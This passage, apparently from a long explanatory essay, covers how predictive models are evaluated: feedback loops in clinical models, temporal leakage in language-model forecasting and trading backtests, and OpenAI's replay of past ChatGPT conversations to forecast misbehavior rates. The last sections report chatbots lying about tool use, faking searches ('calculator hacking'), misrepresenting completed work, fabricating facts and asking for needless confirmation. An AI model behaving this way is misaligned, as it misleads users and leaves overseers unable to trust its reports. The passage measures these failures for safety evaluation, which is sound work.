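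A calibration check would detect a change, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% of those patients now survive. But useful models lose their calibration too. If doctors give cholesterol drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drugs work, fewer of those people have heart attacks than the model predicted. The model's AUC may also fall, and a hospital that judged it by accuracy might withdraw it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. The setting is simple, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, but the examples show that accuracy isn't a general test of benefit.

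Such a model can also keep a hospital from discovering the model's errors. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that decides who may receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If the model excludes stem-cell transplant patients because few of them used to survive, the hospital will have no new records of such patients on ECMO. Doctors then won't notice if better equipment has improved these patients' chances, and retraining can't correct the model.

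### Randomized trials and their costs

Randomization solves part of the problem because it produces the missing outcomes. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, which randomly assigns doctors or other caregivers to work with or without the model and compares their patients' health. In the radiotherapy example, 50% of patients would survive without the model and 40% with it. The trial would reveal this harm whatever happened to the model's accuracy, but some patients would die because of the trial. With 200 patients in each group, the gap of 10 percentage points would also be only about two standard errors, and the evidence would be weaker still if patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes.

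A cheaper method is random exploration. The system occasionally tries an action it would normally avoid and records the probability of choosing it. The lender could approve 200 randomly chosen applicants from those it usually rejects. If 10% of them default and each default costs $10,000, the lender loses $200,000, less any interest it earns, and can estimate the group's default rate with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. It would then have the records required for inverse propensity weighting. Exploration is much harder to justify when a single bad outcome could be fatal or ruin the company.

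Neither method solves the problem of regime change. A randomized test of Zillow Offers that ended in June 2021 would probably have looked good, because Zillow made money on the houses it sold that spring. A small test can also miss the effects of scale. A trial with a few hundred houses would not have shown whether Zillow could find enough renovation crews for nearly 10,000 purchases a quarter, or how owners would behave once they came to expect high offers.

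## Language models asked to predict the past

A researcher who wants to backtest a house-pricing algorithm on 2019 can fit it on sales up to 2018. Doing the same with a large language model is very expensive. Its developer trains it on text up to a date called the training cutoff, and that text may include news reports, court rulings and share prices from the test period. A model with a 2026 cutoff can "forecast" the 2024 US election correctly without any forecasting skill. This problem, called temporal leakage, is a form of look-ahead bias, but filtering the input data cannot remove it because the leaked information is in the model itself.

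Models can retain a lot of this information. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual US shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after the model's cutoff in February 2026, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

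### How the answers get into a test

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways a test can reveal its answers to the model being tested. The most obvious is that the model memorized the outcomes in training. The usual precaution is to ask only about events after the model's training cutoff, but published cutoffs are approximate. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and normally answered that it had no information about later events. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of that month's meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The answer may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a possible meeting in October. Still, Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events after the model's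 release.

Web search can also leak the outcome to the model. Many forecasting systems look up news before they answer, so a backtest has to restrict the search to pages from before the forecast date. Search engines do this badly, partly because publishers update pages without changing the date. A search for Nihon Hidankyo, limited to pages from January through September 2024, returned a page dated January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October.

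Even correctly dated pages can leak information, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" restricted to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned an article about the Electoral College, though the date became strongly associated with US politics only after the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Deleting pages that mention later events wouldn't help, since these pages don't mention any.

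The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A backtest in 2025 can include this question only because she died. Had she lived, there would be no answer to score, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. A model given the date of the test can therefore work out that the answer is "no". Similarly, if the question of whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 was already settled by January 2024, the answer has to be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this flaw. The remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

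Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such dataset includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that in advance. Simple classifiers could answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in this dataset correctly by using shortcuts in them.

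### Skill, recency and leakage

The standard check for memorized outcomes compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, researchers suspect leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested this check on five leading models, using questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. All the questions resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized any outcomes. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score, and so failed the check.

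A backtest score reflects skill, recency and leakage. Skill is what the test is supposed to measure. Recency is the legitimate advantage of having information about the period just before the event. A model whose training text ends in December has more current information for a question about January than for one about the following August. Leakage is having information about the outcome itself. Recency and leakage both depend on the training cutoff, and both make earlier questions look easier.

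Suppose a model's average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.10 on questions before its cutoff and 0.18 on those after it. Without leakage, it might have scored 0.18 on the earlier questions too, in which case leakage explains the whole gap, or 0.10, in which case recency does. It could also have scored 0.25 if the earlier questions were harder. Zhang and Stadie prove that any leakage-free score from 0.10 to 1 is consistent with the data, and that adding more questions doesn't narrow this range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff aren't evidence that the backtest is free of leakage either, because leakage on harder early questions could produce them.

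### How much a partial memory is worth

Zhang and Stadie also work out how much leakage improves a score, under the assumption that it pulls the forecast some fraction *w* of the way from the honest forecast towards the outcome. If *b* is the Brier score of the honest forecast on one question, the remaining error is (1 − *w*) times as large, and the score falls to (1 − *w*)²*b*. The inflation is the difference:

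$$b-(1-w)^2\,b = b\,(2w-w^2)$$

For example, a model would honestly give a 40% chance to an event that then happened:

| Pull towards the outcome (*w*) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the maximum inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.36 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.18 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.09 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

A model whose forecast moves halfway to the true outcome because of leaked information gets three quarters of the benefit of knowing the answer. This can happen even if the model hasn't memorized the outcome. For a recession forecast, reports of layoffs and budget cuts written after the forecast date may be enough to move it that far.

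The formula also implies that leakage matters most when the outcome was surprising. If the forecast without leakage was 95% and the event happened, *b* is only 0.0025, so leakage can barely improve the score. This makes leakage a serious problem for backtests of how a model copes with a regime change, because those periods are full of surprising outcomes. Such outcomes also tend to get heavy press coverage, which makes them easier to memorize.

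To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie planted leakage. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), including articles about 988 forecasting questions, except that they removed the outcomes from one copy's articles. They randomly varied the number of articles per question from 0 to 64. With no articles, the two copies scored the same. One article improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 articles by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063.

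At 64 articles, the benefit was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted a larger benefit on the hardest questions because it assumed a single value of *w*, but the model moved less towards outcomes to which it had assigned very low probabilities. The experiment used one model and gave it additional training rather than a full training run, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models.

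### A jump at the cutoff or a clean control

An auditor can't distinguish recency from leakage by scores alone, so they need something to compare the scores with. Zhang and Stadie propose two options, the first of which uses the cutoff date. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the training text, while memorized outcomes should stop abruptly at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in performance there indicates leakage.

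This method gave clear results for programming problems, where other evidence of contamination already existed. On LiveCodeBench, a set of dated contest problems, the share that GPT-4o solved dropped by 9 percentage points at its cutoff in October 2023. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the drop was 9.5 points at its cutoff in April 2024. Neither model had a significant drop at any other date tested.

On forecasting questions, four recent models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5) had no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with models that had later cutoffs. A more sensitive comparison, with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made in real time, did find a jump of 0.078 in Brier score for GPT-5.5. That result relies on 60 questions on one side of the cutoff and 339 on the other, and it assumes the stated cutoff is correct to within about a month.

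A jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. It can understate leakage, because the training text may contain few articles about the last weeks before the cutoff. It can also overstate leakage, as in the experiment with planted articles, where the jump was 0.052 but the true average inflation was 0.024. Most of those articles had reported that something did not happen, so the model leaned towards "no" in general, which made its forecasts after the cutoff worse.

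The second option is to compare the model with a control model whose training ended before any of the events. Suppose the tested model has a Brier score of 0.12 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it, while the control scores 0.19 and 0.22 on the same questions. The control can't have memorized any outcomes, so its change of 0.03 must come from recency and the difficulty of the questions. The other 0.05 of the tested model's 0.08 gap is leakage, so its corrected score for the earlier period is 0.17.

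The control can be less accurate than the tested model, but without leakage, the two models' performance must change by the same amount over time. A very weak control breaks this assumption. It may have so little information about current events that its scores barely depend on recency, and the comparison then counts the tested model's legitimate use of such information as leakage. With GPT-5 as a carefully matched control, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in Qwen3.5 or four other models. When they used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, Qwen3.5's apparent leakage rose to 0.055.

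These negative results don't rule out leakage, because the comparison with GPT-5 could reliably detect only leakage of about 0.05 to 0.10. That is large compared with the average Brier score of market prices on ForecastBench, which is about 0.08, according to Dominus (2026) in *The Copier Line*.

### Telling a model to forget

The simplest remedy is an instruction such as "use only information from before January 2023". In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models with 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. They compared questions that resolved before all the models' cutoffs with questions that resolved after them. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score, with 91% closed for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics.

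The remaining 52% isn't a clean measure of leakage, because it also comes from a before-and-after comparison and the later questions may have been harder. Comparing two models on the same questions is more convincing. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 came before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better, although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that neither could have memorized. DeepSeek may have benefited from later background knowledge rather than from the outcomes themselves, but the instruction failed in either case because it ruled out using both.

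Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning along with the date limit, about 98% of the explanations didn't mention later events, yet the gap remained. Models trained specifically to reason mentioned later events slightly less often but had larger gaps.

One possible reason for the failure is that models don't understand dates well enough to follow the instruction. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked GPT-4.1 to put historical events in order, after checking that it knew the year of each one. It ordered 45% of the five-event lists perfectly, but none of the 20-event lists. GPT-5 ordered US presidents without mistakes when given enough time to reason. Better models have therefore largely overcome this weakness, but Li and colleagues' results suggest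 that understanding a date limit isn't enough to keep later knowledge out of a forecast.

### Hiding names and checking claims

Another approach is to hide the identity of the companies or events, so that the model can't connect them with its training data. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman review mixed evidence on whether this works. Masking company names worked in short news headlines, but other studies found that models could still identify the companies in long documents. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for trading on Chinese stock markets, therefore checks its masking. It describes four levels of masking and a test in which ten attackers try to recover the hidden identities. Masking also removes legitimate information. An analyst in 2022 knew what Tesla made and who ran it, but a model given only "company S07" has to forecast without that knowledge.

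Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, check each statement in a model's reasoning instead. Their system, TimeSPEC, works as follows:

1. The model searches for pages from before the forecast date and writes a draft forecast with its reasons.
2. A checker splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each one first became public.
3. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which the checker also examines.
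4. The model makes its final forecast from the original question and the approved claims only.

To measure leakage, the researchers rerun the model with different subsets of the claims and estimate how much each claim affects the forecast. They then calculate what share of the total effect comes from claims that are too recent. On 1,942 older questions, TimeSPEC reduced this share by 83% to 89% in three models, compared with date-filtered search alone. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points out of 100.

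They also tried TimeSPEC on three tasks that differ in how much a forecaster could have known in advance. Each task has its own accuracy scale, on which 1 is perfect:

| Task | Accuracy, search only | Accuracy, TimeSPEC | Leaked share, search only | Leaked share, TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank shares by return, December 2019 to June 2020 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 73% | 12% |
| Predict basketball players' salaries | 0.89 | 0.70 | 62% | 13% |
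| Predict US Supreme Court decisions | 0.84 | 0.82 | 33% | 6% |

Performance on the court cases barely fell, presumably because past rulings and the arguments already contained most of the useful evidence. The share rankings lost about half of their advantage over random guessing, which would score 0.5. Nobody in December 2019 could have known that a pandemic would soon ground airlines and fill supermarkets, so even the remaining advantage may come partly from the model's memory. TimeSPEC can't rule this out, because it checks what the model writes, and Li and colleagues found that knowledge can affect a forecast without appearing in the explanation. Zhang, Chen and Stadie acknowledge that their system blocks leaked information but doesn't remove it from the model.

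### Models that have only read old text

The surest way to keep knowledge of later events out of a model is to train it only on text from before the date in question. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) introduces a series called ChronoGPT-Instruct, whose earliest version was trained on nothing written after 1999, so a researcher could test it on more than two decades of later events. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a similar series with a new cutoff for each year. These models depend on accurate dates for their training text, because a misdated article can introduce later knowledge.

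Researchers can also use models trained only on text from before a cutoff date to measure how much leakage matters for a particular task. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) used one to predict the next day's share returns from financial news. Trading on its predictions produced a Sharpe ratio comparable to those of leading models that had read later text, so they concluded that look-ahead bias was modest in this application. That seems plausible for next-day returns, since few people write about how a particular share moved on a particular day. He, Lv and colleagues warn that the bias depends on the model and the task, so their result is weak evidence about bias in forecasts of elections or wars.

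Their main drawback is their small size. Researchers compare them with models of about one to four billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial models. A company that wants to know how a leading model would have handled 2008 can't find out by testing a small one, even if the small one's training text is clean. Training a leading model on old text would be expensive and would have to be repeated for every test date.

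### Trading profits that faded

Some trading programs based on language models have performed much better in backtests than on later data. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published systems with GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. They compared half-year periods before and after that date in which the market rose by similar amounts, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024. The systems' returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period.

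Memorization could explain the decline, and GPT-4o has memorized a lot of market history. It and two other models averaged over 85% on questions about past prices and events, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day in 2022. But Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that a decline after the cutoff can't identify memorization by itself, because market conditions change too. Even two periods with the same overall return can differ in which shares rose and how steadily. Another possible cause is selection. The designers of FinMem, one of the five systems, originally chose its risk setting by its return in the test period, which inflates a backtest even if the model has memorized nothing.

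*Profit Mirage* also reports that when the researchers altered the inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing prices with random ones, the systems left 69% to 82% of their predictions unchanged. This suggests that the systems made little use of the data they received, though a system that predicts a rise most of the time would get a similar result.

Wang's test separates these explanations better. He ran six models through three periods in the US stock market: the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of January to November 2026. He disguised the real names and dates in half of the basic design. He then measured alpha, the return left after subtracting what the market and common investment styles would have earned. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the trades did about as well as buying or selling a random share from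 the same sector on the same day.

All the models had training cutoffs after 2022, so their training data may have covered the markets of 2020 and 2022. On average, they held 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked in February 2020 but only 14% at the bottom in March, so they sold during the crash and missed much of the recovery. GPT-5.6 Luna could recall how shares moved in 2022 when asked directly, but it had no significant alpha in that period. A memory test can therefore show that leakage is possible, but not how much it improved a particular score. The alpha from a single run had a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year, so one run could have detected only very large effects. Average alpha over all the runs was −2.3% a year, which is stronger evidence that memory brought little profit here.

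Leaks in the test program can matter more than the model's memory. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share for a day after good news about earnings and bets against it after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, as many backtests do, the rule could trade at the 4 p.m. closing price on news from the same evening, and it earned 0.32% per trade. With the correct publication times and trades at the next morning's opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade.

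Few published studies allow readers to check for these problems. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 papers on trading with language models, and none fully documented whether each model could have had access to information about its test period. Of the ten papers with suitable dates and real market prices, eight had no continuous test lasting at least a year.

### Questions without an answer yet

A prospective test avoids temporal leakage completely, because a model can't have memorized an outcome that hasn't happened yet. ForecastBench regularly asks AI systems new questions about the future and scores their forecasts as the outcomes become known. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Programs generate the other half from regularly updated data, such as share prices and counts of armed clashes.

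In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions for the first time. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, cautions that the human forecasts date from 2024. The newest AI systems therefore answered different questions than the people did, and the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the questions' difficulty.

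Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems that summer by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The two projects use different methods, but both now find the best AI systems about level with very good human forecasters.

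The meaning of a ForecastBench score depends partly on what information the system receives. On the benchmark's market questions, most systems see a recent market price before they forecast. Dominus calculated that repeating that price would score about 71 on the benchmark's 0-to-100 scale. ForecastBench's own basic models scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it, so copying it would have scored higher. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price. After correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better, though the Cassi system and the superforecasters came closest. Matching a market can still be useful, but a company whose question no market covers would have no price to give the model.

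### The questions and months in the sample

Even without leakage, a score measures performance only on the questions in the test. When Paleka and colleagues examined ForecastBench, 3,220 of its 6,402 questions concerned armed conflict and came from a single database. Its questions from the prediction market Polymarket were heavily weighted towards sport and cryptocurrency. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, replied to the parity announcement in *Not So Fast*. It objects that even some of the market questions can be answered from records, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July so far, and argues that its clients ask about new geopolitical situations and other problems with little data. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but a high average score on one mix of questions doesn't refute it.

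A good average score can also hide poor forecasts of rare events. Suppose half of the questions have a 50% chance of "yes" and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the 5% questions perfectly but answers 50% on all the others has an average Brier score of 0.125 (lower is better). One who answers 5% on every rare-event question but improves the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 averages 0.099 and ranks higher, although someone worried about a financial crisis would probably prefer the first forecaster.

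Many questions from the same period also share a cause. In an invented example, 20 questions about US policy in 2025 all resolve "yes" if the Republicans win the 2024 election and "no" if the Democrats win. A forecaster who gives the Republicans a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.25. Because the Republicans won, a forecaster who gave them a 100% chance scores a perfect 0, and one who gave the Democrats 100% scores 1. The 20 questions are effectively one, so the top model on a large leaderboard may be one that guessed the election correctly. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, each with a different starting date.

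A new language model may have no clean test periods that include a change in conditions. Xu and colleagues note that clean tests of a fixed model can cover only the time since its cutoff. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of the models Wang tested, has a cutoff of June 2026, which left less than five months of clean trading data. Tests on the crash of 2020 and the falling market of 2022 would show more about how it handles a crisis, but its training data may cover both. The 1999 version of ChronoGPT could be tested cleanly on the 2008 crisis, but the result would describe a much weaker model.

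## OpenAI's replay of past conversations through new models

In a test called Deployment Simulation, OpenAI researchers run old ChatGPT conversations through an unreleased model, count how often it misbehaves, and use the count to forecast how often it will misbehave after release. Leakage matters much less in this test than when a model is asked to forecast a past election, whose result may be in its training data, because no news report describes how an unreleased chatbot will answer a particular user.

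Ordinary safety tests can't provide such a forecast because they mostly use prompts that people wrote or selected to provoke bad replies. For example, GPT-5.4 broke OpenAI's harassment policy on 21% of a set of challenging prompts but in only about 0.06% of its replies to real users.

### How the replay works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

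1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it, including the current model's reply.
2. Let the unreleased model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for grading each kind of misbehavior. Another language model applies them to every reply, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast.
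5. After release, apply the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

OpenAI can run the new model and read its reply, whereas the house-buying company had to estimate the results of offers it never made. OpenAI can't see how the user would have responded to the new reply, so its researchers grade only one new reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

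The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results cover ordinary chat.

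### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues forecast 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging self-harm. Most of the other nine concern misleading users, for example by inventing the results of a search. The table shows six of the 20, as rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
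|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, and the actual rate tripled although it was forecast to fall.

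The typical error was much smaller. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, the median forecast across the releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would be 15 or 6.7. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

A "no change" baseline, which repeats the previous model's rates, does about as well as the replay. For GPT-5.4, the baseline's median error, calculated from the published rates, is also about 1.5, and its correlation is 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the replay. Some kinds of misbehavior are a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will have a high correlation.

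The formal comparison used a proper scoring rule based on the probability each forecast gave to the observed counts. The replay beat the "no change" baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but had a slightly worse average score (p = 0.66). This is weak evidence against the method, because with so few categories, one or two can decide the result. For example, the replay would have had the better average if the fabricated facts category were excluded, but would have lost by much more if lying about tools were excluded instead.

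The second baseline was OpenAI's existing benchmark of challenging prompts, real messages on which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers only nine of the content categories. To turn the benchmark's failure rate *x* into a forecast of the real rate *q*, the researchers fitted a line for each category:

$$\ln q = \alpha \ln x + \beta$$

The researchers fitted the baseline, a straight line, to only three earlier models, so its predictions could be far off. For help with nonviolent crime, it predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 11.4. The replay had a better average score than the baseline and did better in six of the nine categories.

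The replay was also better than the challenging prompts at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over the releases of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, 13 rates of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts for seven (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were for extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so they predicted no change. Including smaller changes, the replay was right for 20 of 27 rates and the challenging prompts for 16. For GPT-5.4 alone, each was right for seven of nine. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

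Williams and colleagues also report that the replay beat the "no change" baseline in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Sorting the categories by outcome creates the forecaster's dilemma described in the weather case. A forecast of no change is bound to do badly where rates changed a lot and well where they didn't, and nobody knows before release which categories will change a lot.

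Large increases matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. The rates of three behaviors more than tripled with GPT-5.4. The replay predicted the rate of lying about tools almost exactly. It predicted a much smaller rise in extremism, which is very rare, than occurred, and it predicted that calculator hacking would fall.

### Predictions revised after release

The team registered its predictions and its scoring method publicly, as Bracher and colleagues had done for COVID-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland. But the predictions in the main analysis are not the ones it registered before release:

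- On 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, the team registered its first set.
- From 12 to 26 March, people used GPT-5.4 in the conversations that would later serve as the outcome.
- On 20 April, after making the replay more realistic, the team registered a second set of predictions. The categories, the measurement period and the statistical tests stayed the same.
- On 21 April, members of the team looked at the outcomes for the first time.

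They then found two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had favored the replay. One was an error in the calculations for the challenging prompts. The other was a wrongly copied number, which gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The results changed at each stage:

| Predictions | p-value against "no change" | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
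| Registered before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Registered on 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections to the baselines | 0.66 | 0.047 |

A p-value here is the chance of a lead at least this large if the two methods were equally good, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Only the test in the first row was strictly prospective, and the replay didn't significantly beat either baseline in it. The April predictions were blind because nobody on the team had seen the outcomes, although the outcomes already existed. Blinding protects against tuning the forecasts to fit the answers as long as the team kept to its rule, which outsiders have to take on trust. In its summary, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered and doesn't mention the revision.

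The comparison with "no change" is fragile, since correcting the miscopied number turned the replay's small average lead into a small deficit. Williams and colleagues caution that the final result against challenging prompts isn't confirmatory either, because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes.

### Changed conversations and an imperfect replay

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. If *r*(5.4→5.2) is the rate when GPT-5.4 answers old GPT-5.2 conversations, *r*(5.4→5.4) the rate when it answers its own, and *r*(5.4) the rate in real use, then

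$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}$$

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed conversations, and the second measures the fidelity of the replay.

Suppose the real rate of some misbehavior is 40 per 100,000, but replaying the same conversations gives 10 and replaying older ones gives 8. The forecast, which comes from the older conversations, is a fifth of the real rate. Using older conversations contributes a factor of 0.8 (8/10), and the replay contributes a factor of 0.25 (10/40). If the older conversations had given 30, the forecast would have been three quarters of the real rate and looked fairly good, but only because a threefold overestimate from the older conversations offset most of the fourfold underestimate from the replay.

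In the real data, most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the new model through different software from what serves real users. They have since corrected this.

The finding is encouraging, because engineers can improve a replay but can't control what people will ask. But the conversations had little time to change. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December 2025 and January 2026 and the GPT-5.4 ones from March, and the product and users were much the same. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

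In the typical category, rates also varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, but the categories that moved most changed more between models. This suggests replaying only the latest conversations, as in a rolling-origin test with a short window. However, OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during those weeks, which may explain some of the weekly variation.

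The search for new kinds of misbehavior also depends on the quality of the replay. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's automated search would have found it in a replay before release. This is the search's one success, because calculator hacking was the only new misalignment the researchers know of in ChatGPT during the period. If it had first appeared with GPT-5.4, the replay would have contained only about a twentieth as many examples as real use. For GPT-5.4, the search of real conversations found nothing new. Assuming the search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times in the sample, the team concluded that no new type occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

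### Conversations two to three years old

Williams and colleagues also tested the method on much older conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats. The chats date from April 2023 to May 2024 and came from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. The resulting forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The forecasts picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

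In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a similar test on five models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide, but the real rates span four orders of magnitude, so the forecasts still separate common failures from very rare ones. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use, although the original conversations were with models that didn't do this. Old prompts can therefore reveal a new model's faults, as long as people still make similar requests.

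The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, which carry out longer tasks with tools. These include lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work and promising to work in the background. Errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. That figure seems inconsistent with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories. The two were probably averaged differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A gap still makes sense, because the WildChat conversations in the sample rarely put a model in a position to claim that it has finished a long job. About two thirds of them have at most two messages from the user, and 3% contain only a greeting.

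Besides being older than today's traffic, WildChat comes from users who chose to make their chats public, and the earlier replies in each conversation came from weaker models. The extra error is therefore not due only to two or three years of change. It may also understate how much accuracy is lost by using old data, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, where agents' work is much less common than in OpenAI's coding product.

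OpenAI's conversations are private, but outside researchers can use WildChat. These researchers usually can't see a model's written reasoning, which matters for judging whether the model misled someone on purpose. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in forecasts of misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, though forecasts of concealed uncertainty got about three times worse.

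They also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that invents high-stakes situations to test models, had ranked 11 of the same models, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because everyday failures predict dangerous ones or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect everyday failures. Neither ranking has been checked against the other companies' real conversations.

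### Prompts that don't look like a test

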